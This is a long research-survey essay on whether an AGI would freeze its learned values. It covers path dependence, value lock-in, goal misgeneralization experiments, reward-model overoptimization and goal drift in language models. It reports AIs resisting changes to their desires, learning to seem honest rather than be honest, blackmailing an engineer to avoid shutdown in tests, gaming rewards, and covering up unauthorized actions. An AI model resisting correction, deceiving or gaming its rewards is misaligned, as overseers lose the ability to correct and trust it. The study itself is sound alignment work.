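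The same commenter questions whether people handle truly new moral cases well. An ancient Egyptian, for example, would probably find modern morality appalling, partly because it neglects the god Ra. The commenter knows of no general solution except to freeze both the values and the concepts they are based on. That would keep the concepts behind a frozen desire from changing, but it would also stop part of the world model from learning, and Byrnes thinks an AGI needs that learning to be useful.

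Another commenter guessed that Byrnes's moral verdicts after a day's reflection would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. The commenter gave only a 0.7 chance that most people would end up close to one another after very long reflection, because their innate drives may differ and the outcome may depend on where they start. If people would diverge, giving an AGI humanlike instincts would not guarantee that it extended its values as any particular person would.

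Byrnes replies that the unusual cases are more familiar to language models than they seem. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a question about uploads has many precedents. A real test would be as unfamiliar to the model as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He agrees that current models are "basically fine", but attributes this mainly to their imitation of human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that a brain-like AGI would not learn behavior this way. Seeing people queue for ice cream would teach it how to get ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it wanted some. He also expects reinforcement learning to increasingly shape even language models, and competition to favor more aggressive and determined AIs.

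He answers that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, especially from those they admire. In his view, new moral movements still draw on innate feelings. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, draws mostly on compassion, while nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because that appeals to no innate feeling. But he told the first commenter that he might have been thinking about the illusion surrounding "human flourishing" wrongly, and that he might write a follow-up.

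The objection shows that an AI can learn to extend moral concepts without having human instincts, at least to cases that people have written about. A frozen brain-like AGI could learn this too, because its world model would still be learning and could predict what thoughtful people would say about uploads. Whether the AGI would act on that prediction depends on what it wanted when it froze. If it wanted whatever careful human reflection would endorse, it could use its growing knowledge of people to judge each new case. If it wanted human flourishing as it understood the concept early on, it would learn only that people disagreed with it. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal as complicated as "what an idealized version of us would want".

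There is also some doubt about how well current models extend concepts. *Value generalisation 2* distinguishes reasoning well about a case from noticing that the case is unusual and finding the features that matter. Its example comes from the story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was told that Diogenes was gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model recognized the similarity to the story but insisted that the fellow was human, without raising the possibility that he might be a chicken. A commenter objected that people at the scene would have seen the bird, while the model had only a few words of description. A single misleading prompt is weak evidence about models' abilities, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at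 Ethics?*, written by a moral philosopher, treats their progress in moral reasoning as a real technical achievement. Still, an AGI would face the same difficulty if somebody described an upload to it as a large file that produced humanlike text.

### How bad the failure would be

Researchers mostly agree that a powerful agent that gamed its reward function would fail obviously and disastrously, but they disagree about what would happen if an agent extended a decent concept badly. Some expect scheming, human extinction and a universe full of something worthless. Others expect the AGI to go wrong gradually, make philosophical mistakes, or bring about a good future that falls well short of the best one. Byrnes points to an argument between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and expects gross failures, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects something milder.

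Byrnes leans toward expecting gross failure. Besides the illusion about positive-sounding concepts, he believes most common-sense ideas of the good rest on hopelessly confused concepts that will "shatter into dust" once people understand the world better. He admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument". He also warns that philosophical mistakes can be serious, giving "slavery is fine" as an example.

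According to LessWrong's entry on ontological crises, an AI that could no longer make sense of the world might be harmless, while one that kept pursuing its old goals in a new world might threaten humanity's existence. Designers might notice some changes in time to fix them and miss others until something went wrong. Gradual failures would be harder to fix in an AGI that had frozen its desires, because it would have a reason to resist changes to them even after people noticed the problem.

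*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports a milder forecast. It argues that safety will depend mostly on whether AIs refuse options for rogue behavior, such as seizing power, and much less on whether they want the same long-term outcomes as people. Their motives for refusing need not be human-like, as long as they produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations an AI actually meets. An AGI that had a poor idea of flourishing but firmly refused to override people would leave them free to object and to run their own lives. That protection would depend on the AGI's concept of a person. If the concept excluded uploads, the AGI could switch off a server full of them without considering that it had overridden anyone.

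## Which values would be fixed, and whether early mistakes would be kept

An AGI that set the learning rate for its desires to zero while it cared about people would keep caring about them, within the limits of its idea of a person. But this would equally preserve any other desire that reward had taught it, such as wanting to win arguments or to please whoever was in the room.

The AGI would not regard such a desire as a mistake. A commenter on the plan Byrnes published in 2023 described how this happens in people. Byrnes had argued that someone who loves the moon would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and convince themselves it was the moon, because their present desires would rate that plan badly. The commenter replied that a person who knows the moon only as a white disc may already be protecting the paper circle in the belief that it is the moon. If a friend explains that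 the moon is a distant rock, accepting this would mean giving up something easy to protect for something they may be unable to protect, and they judge that trade by a standard that counts the paper as the moon. The commenter thinks people do this all the time. For example, someone may claim to value peace and harmony but avoid every argument, which leaves the quarrels unresolved.

### Order, surroundings and chance

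If reward kept shaping an AGI's desires until they matched the reward function, people could reason about its behavior by reading the code and asking which strategies would score highly. They could not foresee everything, just as nobody can predict the next move of the chess program Stockfish. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that prediction is harder if the AGI itself freezes its desires, because the ones it keeps depend on the order in which it would acquire them. That order may depend on quirks of the learning algorithm, the training environment, and perhaps even the random numbers used to set up the network. Byrnes calls this path dependence.

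The update rule from the worked example on helping shows how much the order of experiences matters. Suppose two AGIs have the same code and a learning rate of 0.1, and both initially value honesty at 0. Each gives honest answers in 40 conversations. In 20 of these, careful users check the answers, and honesty earns a reward of 0.8. In the other 20, careless users check nothing, and honesty earns 0.2. The AGI that meets the careful users first ends up valuing honesty at 0.26, because the lower rewards in later conversations reduce the value, while the AGI that meets the careful users last ends up at 0.72.

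If both AGIs kept talking to an even mix of users, both values would move toward about 0.5, and the order of their early conversations would stop mattering. A freeze after 40 conversations would make the difference between the two values permanent.

Byrnes considers path dependence a minor danger compared with concept extrapolation, partly because people could still make some guesses about the result. Path dependence also matters most when the AGI chooses when to freeze its values. Programmers planning a freeze could arrange the training around it, and in this example they would save the careful users for last.

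### Why the wrong lesson may come first

Path dependence would be less worrying if good desires tended to form early. Stopping a statistical model's training early often helps, because the model learns the simple, real pattern in the data first and starts fitting the noise later. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a similar hope for AI. Human values might be simpler for an AI to learn than the exact process that produces its training data, so some method that favors simplicity could leave it with human values.

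Byrnes doubts that what designers want is simpler than similar things they don't want. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". An agent needs to model what the other person believes to learn either rule. But getting caught immediately annoys the other person, so he is "pretty sure" that an agent would learn the bad rule first. In that case there would be no early period of good desires to preserve.

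*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* applies this to an AGI that wants the approval of a particular person, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. When Hugh approved, the AGI may sometimes have been honest and sometimes only have seemed honest. Hugh's approval is all these cases have in common. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to want to come across in ways Hugh likes, and he thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. He doubts that an AGI would first win approval by good means and only later by deceptive ones, which would allow a well-timed freeze to keep the good motives.

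In goal misgeneralization, an AI pursues a wrong goal that happened to fit its training experience, and experiments with existing AI systems have produced examples. Byrnes's claim about honesty is more specific and rests on reasoning about which signals reach the learner soonest. If Hugh discovered a lie a month later, that evidence could separate the two desires, but an AGI that had frozen its values by then would not learn from it.

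Programmers might be able to change the order by adding a different drive. Byrnes suggests an innate dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things. An AGI with this drive would have its own reasons to enjoy clear explanations and would come to admire people who gave them. Through Approval Reward, it might then take pride in being clear and honest itself. Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way. He admits that the mechanism is convoluted and that he is still unsure of some details.

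### Plans that rely on good early values

Some researchers hope that an AGI will protect its early values. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner described a detailed scenario of this kind in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). To avoid the complexity of human values, he asked only how to train an AI that would make lots of diamonds, and he counted the scenario as a success even if the AI killed everyone.

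Turner's AI has already learned the concept of a diamond from a large dataset. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects they put in a diamond's place. At this stage the AI knows nothing about its training, so it cannot fake an interest in diamonds to avoid being changed. Later it plays chess and solves mazes, always with a diamond at the end. Since every reward involves a diamond, its desire for diamonds grows more than any other. Its desire for human approval stays weak because approval rarely leads to reward.

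Eventually the AI understands its own learning well enough to foresee that losing its desire for diamonds would mean fewer diamonds. It may then install tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift, limit the influence of its other desires, and override some updates.

Turner lists several open questions, including whether the AI would form the right concept of a diamond and attach a desire to it. He also asks what would happen to an AI's desire to be near diamonds if the AI thought it was a robot and then discovered it was running on a server farm. He considers such questions closer to ordinary research problems than to impossible ones.

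The story plausibly explains how an early desire could become permanent, but the same process would work equally well for a desire for anything that was present whenever the AI got rewarded. An AGI trained to care about people might instead come to want the look of a satisfied customer. Turner's AI also picks up a desire for power, because power helps with many tasks, and it has to stop that desire from taking over. *Value drift threat models* warns that an AI would not be safe just because one of its thousand desires matched human values exactly, since training shaped all of them together to score well on some measure.

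Thane Ruthenis makes a more general case in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point in training after which an AI's abilities increase sharply, much as human abilities did with the rise of civilization. Ruthenis expects many safety methods to fail there, but thinks a sufficiently safe goal would survive because the AI would defend it. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who spread their genes. Modern people mostly don't aim to do this, but they still pursue and try to protect the values they acquired along the way.

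If he is right, programmers need to give an AI a good goal only when its ability is roughly human. He thinks people would be worse off if training could keep changing an AI's goals forever, because they would then have to make sure those goals stayed good in an AI far more intelligent than they are.

Ruthenis also warns that an AI at the turning point would be about as flawed as people, who are not very good at protecting their values. It might fail to protect its goal and let training change it slightly, or misunderstand what it wants and set that misunderstanding "in stone". He suggests that programmers could take the AI out of training at that point and let it read what researchers have written about alignment, though he calls this risky. A critic of this line of argument added that an AI could keep its goal perfectly and still stop doing what people want, because greater abilities would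 let it find better ways to satisfy that goal.

In 2023, Byrnes described a plan to install a desire for human flourishing in an AGI and then limit later updates. This would depend less on luck, since programmers would choose which desire to protect, but they would first have to find the right concept inside the AGI. Byrnes considered looking for whatever is active when a character in a video says "human flourishing", but acknowledged that this might pick out the idea of someone saying those words. If so, the limit on updates would protect a desire for the wrong thing.

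The programmers would also have to time their intervention carefully, stepping in after the AGI understood human flourishing but before it was willing and able to undermine them. Byrnes hoped there would be such a period. His later doubts about the plan were mainly about concept extrapolation.

### Small steps that add up

If an AGI's values were good, its designers might still be tempted to leave the updates on, because each one changes those values so little. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the danger in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

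Suppose the original Gandhi would be comfortable taking five pills and no more. After the fifth, he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and he now thinks 90% would be fine. If every later Gandhi is willing to take five more pills, then after 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

The agent described earlier judged each update separately and failed to notice where the updates were leading. Gandhi may see where the pills lead and still end up a murderer, because each pill also changes the person who decides when to stop. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself while he still has his original values. He could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. Its position is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because everyone,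 including the later Gandhi, treats it as the limit.

An AGI could build a similar fence by storing a copy of its original desires and rejecting any update that would take it too far from them. But the same fence would have kept a cruel man cruel if each pill had made him 1% kinder.

In a discussion of his 2023 plan, Byrnes said he wants an AI to accept changes to bad desires and resist changes to good ones. He would like the AI to be happy about the process that improves its desires, or else unable to stop it. He wants that process finished, or at least far along, before the AI can do anything large and irreversible. Eventually he would like to trust the AI's desires more than the process that shaped them, and he would then let the AI edit that process.

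On this schedule, the AGI should begin to resist change only after its desires have become trustworthy, because resistance is dangerous before then and useful afterward. But under the instrumental argument, the AGI has a reason to resist as soon as it can foresee a change it doesn't want, even if its desires aren't trustworthy yet.

### Choosing when to stop

A small model shows the difficulty of timing a freeze. The numbers are invented. Let t be the number of steps of training, and let the error be the distance between the AGI's desires and the ones its designers intended. Part of the error comes from unfinished learning. It starts at 0.5 and falls by a fifth with each step. The rest comes from specification gaming, which adds 0.02 per step as the AGI finds more flaws in the reward function. The total is then:

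E(t) = 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ + 0.02t

| Steps before the freeze | Error from unfinished learning | Error from specification gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Another step is worth taking if it removes more error than it adds. The eighth step removes about 0.021 and adds 0.02, so it is barely worth taking. The ninth also adds 0.02 but removes only 0.017. The designers should therefore freeze the AGI's desires after step 8, when the total error is about 0.24.

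Even this ideal freeze permanently leaves nearly half of the original error. The designers also can't see the table, only the AGI's score on the reward function. Specification gaming raises that score, so the AGI may look best when it is gaming the most. Suppose the designers guess that gaming adds 0.02 per step when it really adds 0.05. The best time to stop would then be step 4, with an error of 0.40. Their guess leads them to stop at step 8 instead, with an error of 0.48, which is hardly better than no training.

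The model also assumes that early learning moves the AGI toward the intended desires, which may be false if Byrnes is right about honesty. Suppose the AGI learns to seem honest, and as a result the error from unfinished learning starts at 0.5 but never falls below 0.3, with the gap above 0.3 shrinking by a fifth each step. If gaming again adds 0.02 per step, the total error is lowest at step 4, where it is 0.46. If the AGI learned the wrong thing from the start and no later step corrected it, there would be no good time to stop.

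An AGI that made the decision itself would freeze its values once it understood its learning and could interfere with it, whether that happened at step 3 or step 20. It would not aim for step 8, because its error, judged by its current desires, is zero at every step.

### The young Russian and his later self

The model treats the designers' intentions as the correct target. But designers can be wrong about what is good, and an AGI built to match their values exactly would inherit their errors. As people grow older, they sometimes correct such errors and sometimes abandon good ideals.

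In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks to revoke it, and asks her to regard the man who does so as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit approves because, in his view, she made her promise to the younger self, who no longer exists and so cannot release her from it.

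*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. If his later self is too different to release the wife from her promise, he is also different enough that the young man had no right to give away his inheritance. On Parfit's account, one self cannot bind another by a promise. Beck adds that twenty years would have changed the wife too, so her promise may no longer bind her. The husband has also kept many of his memories and character traits, and she made her promise to all of him, including the parts that were not socialist.

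If the AGI's freeze works, there may be no later self with different ideals for the earlier one to wrong. The Russian's document binds a man who now wants something else, but a frozen AGI would still want what it wanted before. The AGI could also respond better to new facts. If giving the land away turned out to harm the peasants, the document would still transfer it, but an AGI with a frozen desire to help them could change its plan.

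Beck's objection is stronger when it concerns other people, because a powerful AGI's early desires might bind generations who never agreed to them. The Russian's arrangement also doesn't depend on his ideals being good. If he had believed in his youth that peasants should never own land, he could have used a similar document and promise to stop himself from acting on the sympathy he felt for them at fifty.

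### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. He thinks people should avoid it for now, because the values that dominate today are unlikely to be the best ones. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make lock-in technically feasible, perhaps for millions of years. Human values change as one generation replaces another, but software can copy itself exactly and check the copies for errors.

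The comments on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* contain a dispute about how bad a lock-in of values would be. One commenter wrote that he and people from 500 years ago would each make a mess of the galaxy by the other's standards if put in charge of it. People then were bigoted and warlike, and some burned cats alive for entertainment.

Others replied that most of these differences are superficial. One argued that people in different cultures mostly share underlying values, such as safety and happiness, and differ in their strategies for achieving them. Another guessed that even the cat-burners would be satisfied with fake cats after enough reflection. The first commenter had anticipated part of this reply. He said that we call love and laughter "human values" because they are the ones that survived, so it is no surprise that we share them with our ancestors.

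In the comments, Ruthenis came to doubt that two modern people would arrive at the same values even after fully working out their own. But he still thought that Stone Age and modern people might give the same answer if asked to write a utility function that would make all humans happy and given thousands of years to think.

Freezing the AGI's values would do relatively little harm if past cruelty came mostly from false beliefs and poor strategies, because its world model would keep correcting both. But if the cruelty came from what people wanted, a freeze in 1500 would have preserved it. These causes are hard to separate in a brain-like AGI, since its value function may rate a custom highly without recording whether the AGI wants it for its own sake. An AGI raised in a society that enjoyed burning cats might like burning cats, and learning more about cats would not necessarily change that.

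Leaving values open also has drawbacks. One participant in the thread considered slow drift normal and worried mainly about sudden changes that somebody forces on everyone else. The commenter who had raised the 500-year example replied that Gandhi's fall would still be a tragedy if it happened gradually. He wanted safeguards against the drift that strange future environments might cause in people.

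### The value drift dilemma

In 2026, Byrnes named this conflict the "value drift dilemma". If designers don't lock in some of an AGI's current values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in rules out moral growth and creates an AGI that may break under those same changes. He notes that people would face the same dilemma about the future of their own societies even if AGI were impossible.

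In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he tentatively makes the same choice as for the visceral reaction updating dilemma, which is to keep the AGI learning and trust its foresight to preserve what matters to it. He also hopes to postpone part of the problem by having the AGI mostly study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds, so that it could help think about some radical changes before anyone made them. However, philosophy alone could still bring on an ontological crisis.

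Byrnes tests his trust in the AGI's foresight with a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants to maximize pleasure but also to follow social norms. It might gradually and unintentionally shift those norms until people accepted a universe filled with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. The optimist answers that an AGI that cared about norms would notice the pattern and object to it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, the optimist argues, but a single dominant AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong and the problem can be solved in principle, but he still thinks the failure could happen in practice. Avoiding it depends on balancing the AGI's motives, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

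With foresight, the AGI could avoid Gandhi's mistake, but it would also decide which values to protect. It would choose based on the desires it had by then, so if it had learned a strong desire by mistake early on, it would protect that desire just as it would protect its compassion.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead, so that it could reject a series that ended with it approving of torture. He wrote that the difficulty is stopping it from also rejecting a good change because the AI would lose some accident of its random starting state, which he called "concept 6a67d". He thought this would take a decent starting point and some motive to defer to human feedback regardless of the expected results. That motive would itself be a learned desire, so the AGI would need to acquire it before it could stop its own updates.

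## Experiments with trained AI systems

Nobody has tested whether a brain-like AGI would stop its own reward learning, because nobody has built one. The closest evidence comes from simpler systems. Researchers have trained game-playing agents with reward and watched what they pursued after training ended. They have searched for the outputs that a fixed evaluator rates highest and checked whether those outputs were any good. They have also given language models long tasks to see whether the models keep to their goals. A language model in use resembles an agent whose learning has stopped, in that developers usually leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. In all these experiments, people decided when to stop the learning, so the results provide some evidence about what stopping would preserve but hardly any about whether an agent would choose to stop.

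### Wrong goals that outlast training

In the video game CoinRun, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin gave the only reward and always lay at the far right. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running to the right had earned as much reward as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

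This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The agents didn't plan with a world model, but they had a critic, which corresponds to Byrnes's value function. The researchers found that the critic rated positions at the end of a level much higher than those elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to its ratings. An agent with this critic could protect its values perfectly and still not value coins.

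The critic's ratings peaked just in front of the end wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor had learned a different wrong goal, which was to keep going right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents ran through it and continued right all 114 times they reached it. An agent's habits and its value function can thus learn different wrong goals from the same rewards.

In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

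When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more random levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could handle coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese somewhere in the upper right corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

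This remedy works only while the agent is still learning. An agent that froze its desires before it met any of the unusual levels would keep running to the right. The researchers also knew which two goals they needed to separate, and they could easily move a coin. Separating honesty from seeming honest would require training cases in which a lie fools everyone and still earns less reward than the truth. Such cases are hard to arrange if the reward depends on what people notice.

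*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) kept learning on the new levels without reward information and generalized to the correct goal. If unrewarded experience can help an agent work out what its earlier rewards were for, a frozen AGI could collect plenty of it, since its world model would still be learning. But a total freeze would prevent that experience from changing what the AGI wants.

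### Values that hold only near their training

Training can also leave a language model's values ambiguous. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of good behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage in between, in which the model trains on documents about the values its developers want it to have. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. This is a case of path dependence, because the earlier training affected what the model learned from the later training.

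In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how far training on good behavior carries over to fictional dilemmas in which a model can get what it wants by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Using transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

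Their most efficient training data looked quite unlike the tests and consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader check for misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

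By contrast, training on close copies of a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on dilemmas that closely resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who froze an AGI's desires because it had passed a test might likewise preserve values that hold only in situations like the test.

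Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models' behavior kept improving during it. So further reward learning does not necessarily weaken good values. But this is limited evidence about an agent that learns from reward for years, because Anthropic chose some of those later rewards to encourage good behavior.

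Other work at the company suggests that such successes are far from routine. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December note on his team's plans, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

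### Searching against a fixed evaluator

A value function that is right about most ordinary cases can still fail when an agent searches hard for the options the function rates highest. The standard experiments on this problem use reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models to supply reward when they train chatbots. In a discussion of freezing reward learning, however, a reward model is more like a frozen value function than a source of reward, because it learns from experience, stops learning, and is then used to pick good options.

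In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to compare a reward model's ratings with the true quality of the answers at every stage of optimization. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against a small model's ratings and used the large model to measure the answers' true quality.

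One way to optimize is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest rating. As n grew, true quality first rose and then fell. It followed the formula:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in true quality over an average answer. The distance d measures how far selection moves the answers from the chatbot's usual ones, and for best-of-n its square is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it up to 60,000.

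The table below uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers considered | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 |

A brain-like AGI would do something similar whenever it thought of many plans and carried out the one its value function rated highest. Suppose the true worth of its plans has a standard deviation of 1, and its value function makes independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-rated of 10 plans will have an average rating of about 2.2 and an average true worth of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The agent still gains by considering more plans, but it overrates its choice by a larger amount, because a plan's high rating can come from a large error as well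 as from its true worth.

Random errors like these slow the improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from options unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may rate extremely long ones highest even though they are no better. An AGI that had become far better at inventing plans since its early learning could easily come up with such options.

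If the AGI were still learning from reward, a plan rated 4.6 that brought a reward of only 2.3 would produce a large negative prediction error, and the update rule would lower the rating to correct part of that error. With the learning rate at zero, the rating would stay the same and the agent would keep choosing similar plans. Its world model could still correct a false forecast, such as a belief that a medicine would work. But if the agent had forecast the result correctly and only rated it too highly, the result would not surprise it, and it would judge the plan a success.

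Fresh feedback should therefore help, and Gao and colleagues estimated by how much. For reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-n, their formula for true quality at distance d is d(α − β ln d). If developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh judgments before each round, final quality increases by βd ln k. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and k = 4, the gain is about 0.7. This gain is calculated from their formula, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

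The new judgments in that calculation come from the standard the researchers want to satisfy. A brain-like AGI would instead get its corrections from its reward function, so continued learning would bring back the risk of specification gaming. Gao and colleagues also warn that their set-up does not model any gap between the labels and what people intend.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization.

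In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much further one can safely search when the evaluator has learned from more data. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons the evaluator learned from and K is the square of the distance d. They tested how the gain depends on M with evaluators trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For each evaluator, they searched among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions and measured the peak quality. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak.

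Extra data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. Doubling the K worth using would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

If an AGI froze its desires, M would stop growing, while its improving world model would let it search through more and more plans. If the formula carries over, the extra search would eventually stop producing better results by the original standard, and Gao's curves suggest that results could then get worse. The comparison is loose because the mathematical model assumes that somebody picks the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards, whereas an AGI would learn mostly from things it had chosen to do.

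### Behavior that shifts while the weights stay fixed

A language model's behavior depends on its weights and its context, which is all the text it receives as input, including its instructions and its own earlier replies. The context grows during a long task, so the model may stop pursuing its original goal even though its weights haven't changed.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. News articles and emails from staff and investors then pushed the model toward the opposite goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score was how much the share of the budget invested as instructed fell under this pressure. A model that invested 80% of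 its budget as instructed without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that the goal was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Pressure worked best when it appealed to something the models had learned in training, such as being helpful. For example, an email about helping pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand.

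In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while so they could cut emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. The models generally did worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

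As with the agent that hoarded keys, a means seemed to have become the goal, but the cause was different. Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier replies. When they replaced those replies with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of strings increased, but a single block of filler text of the same length had much less effect. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

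*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025. Under the original pressure, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the instructed goal. In a harder takeover, after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 steps. Many of the other models identified the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

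A model can also stick to an old goal for too long. In another of Menon's experiments, models pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote their original instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting mostly switched. Both errors, drifting from a goal and failing to update it, can therefore occur in a model whose weights are fixed.

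These tests concern goals that a model receives in its instructions, while a brain-like AGI's desires would be in its value function. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) comes closer to the AGI's case because it set instructions against values that the models had acquired in training. The agents readily broke a rule that conflicted with security or privacy, and violations tended to increase as the session went on. They mostly resisted pressure to give up security or privacy, though one of the three models, Grok Code Fast 1, did drift away from privacy.

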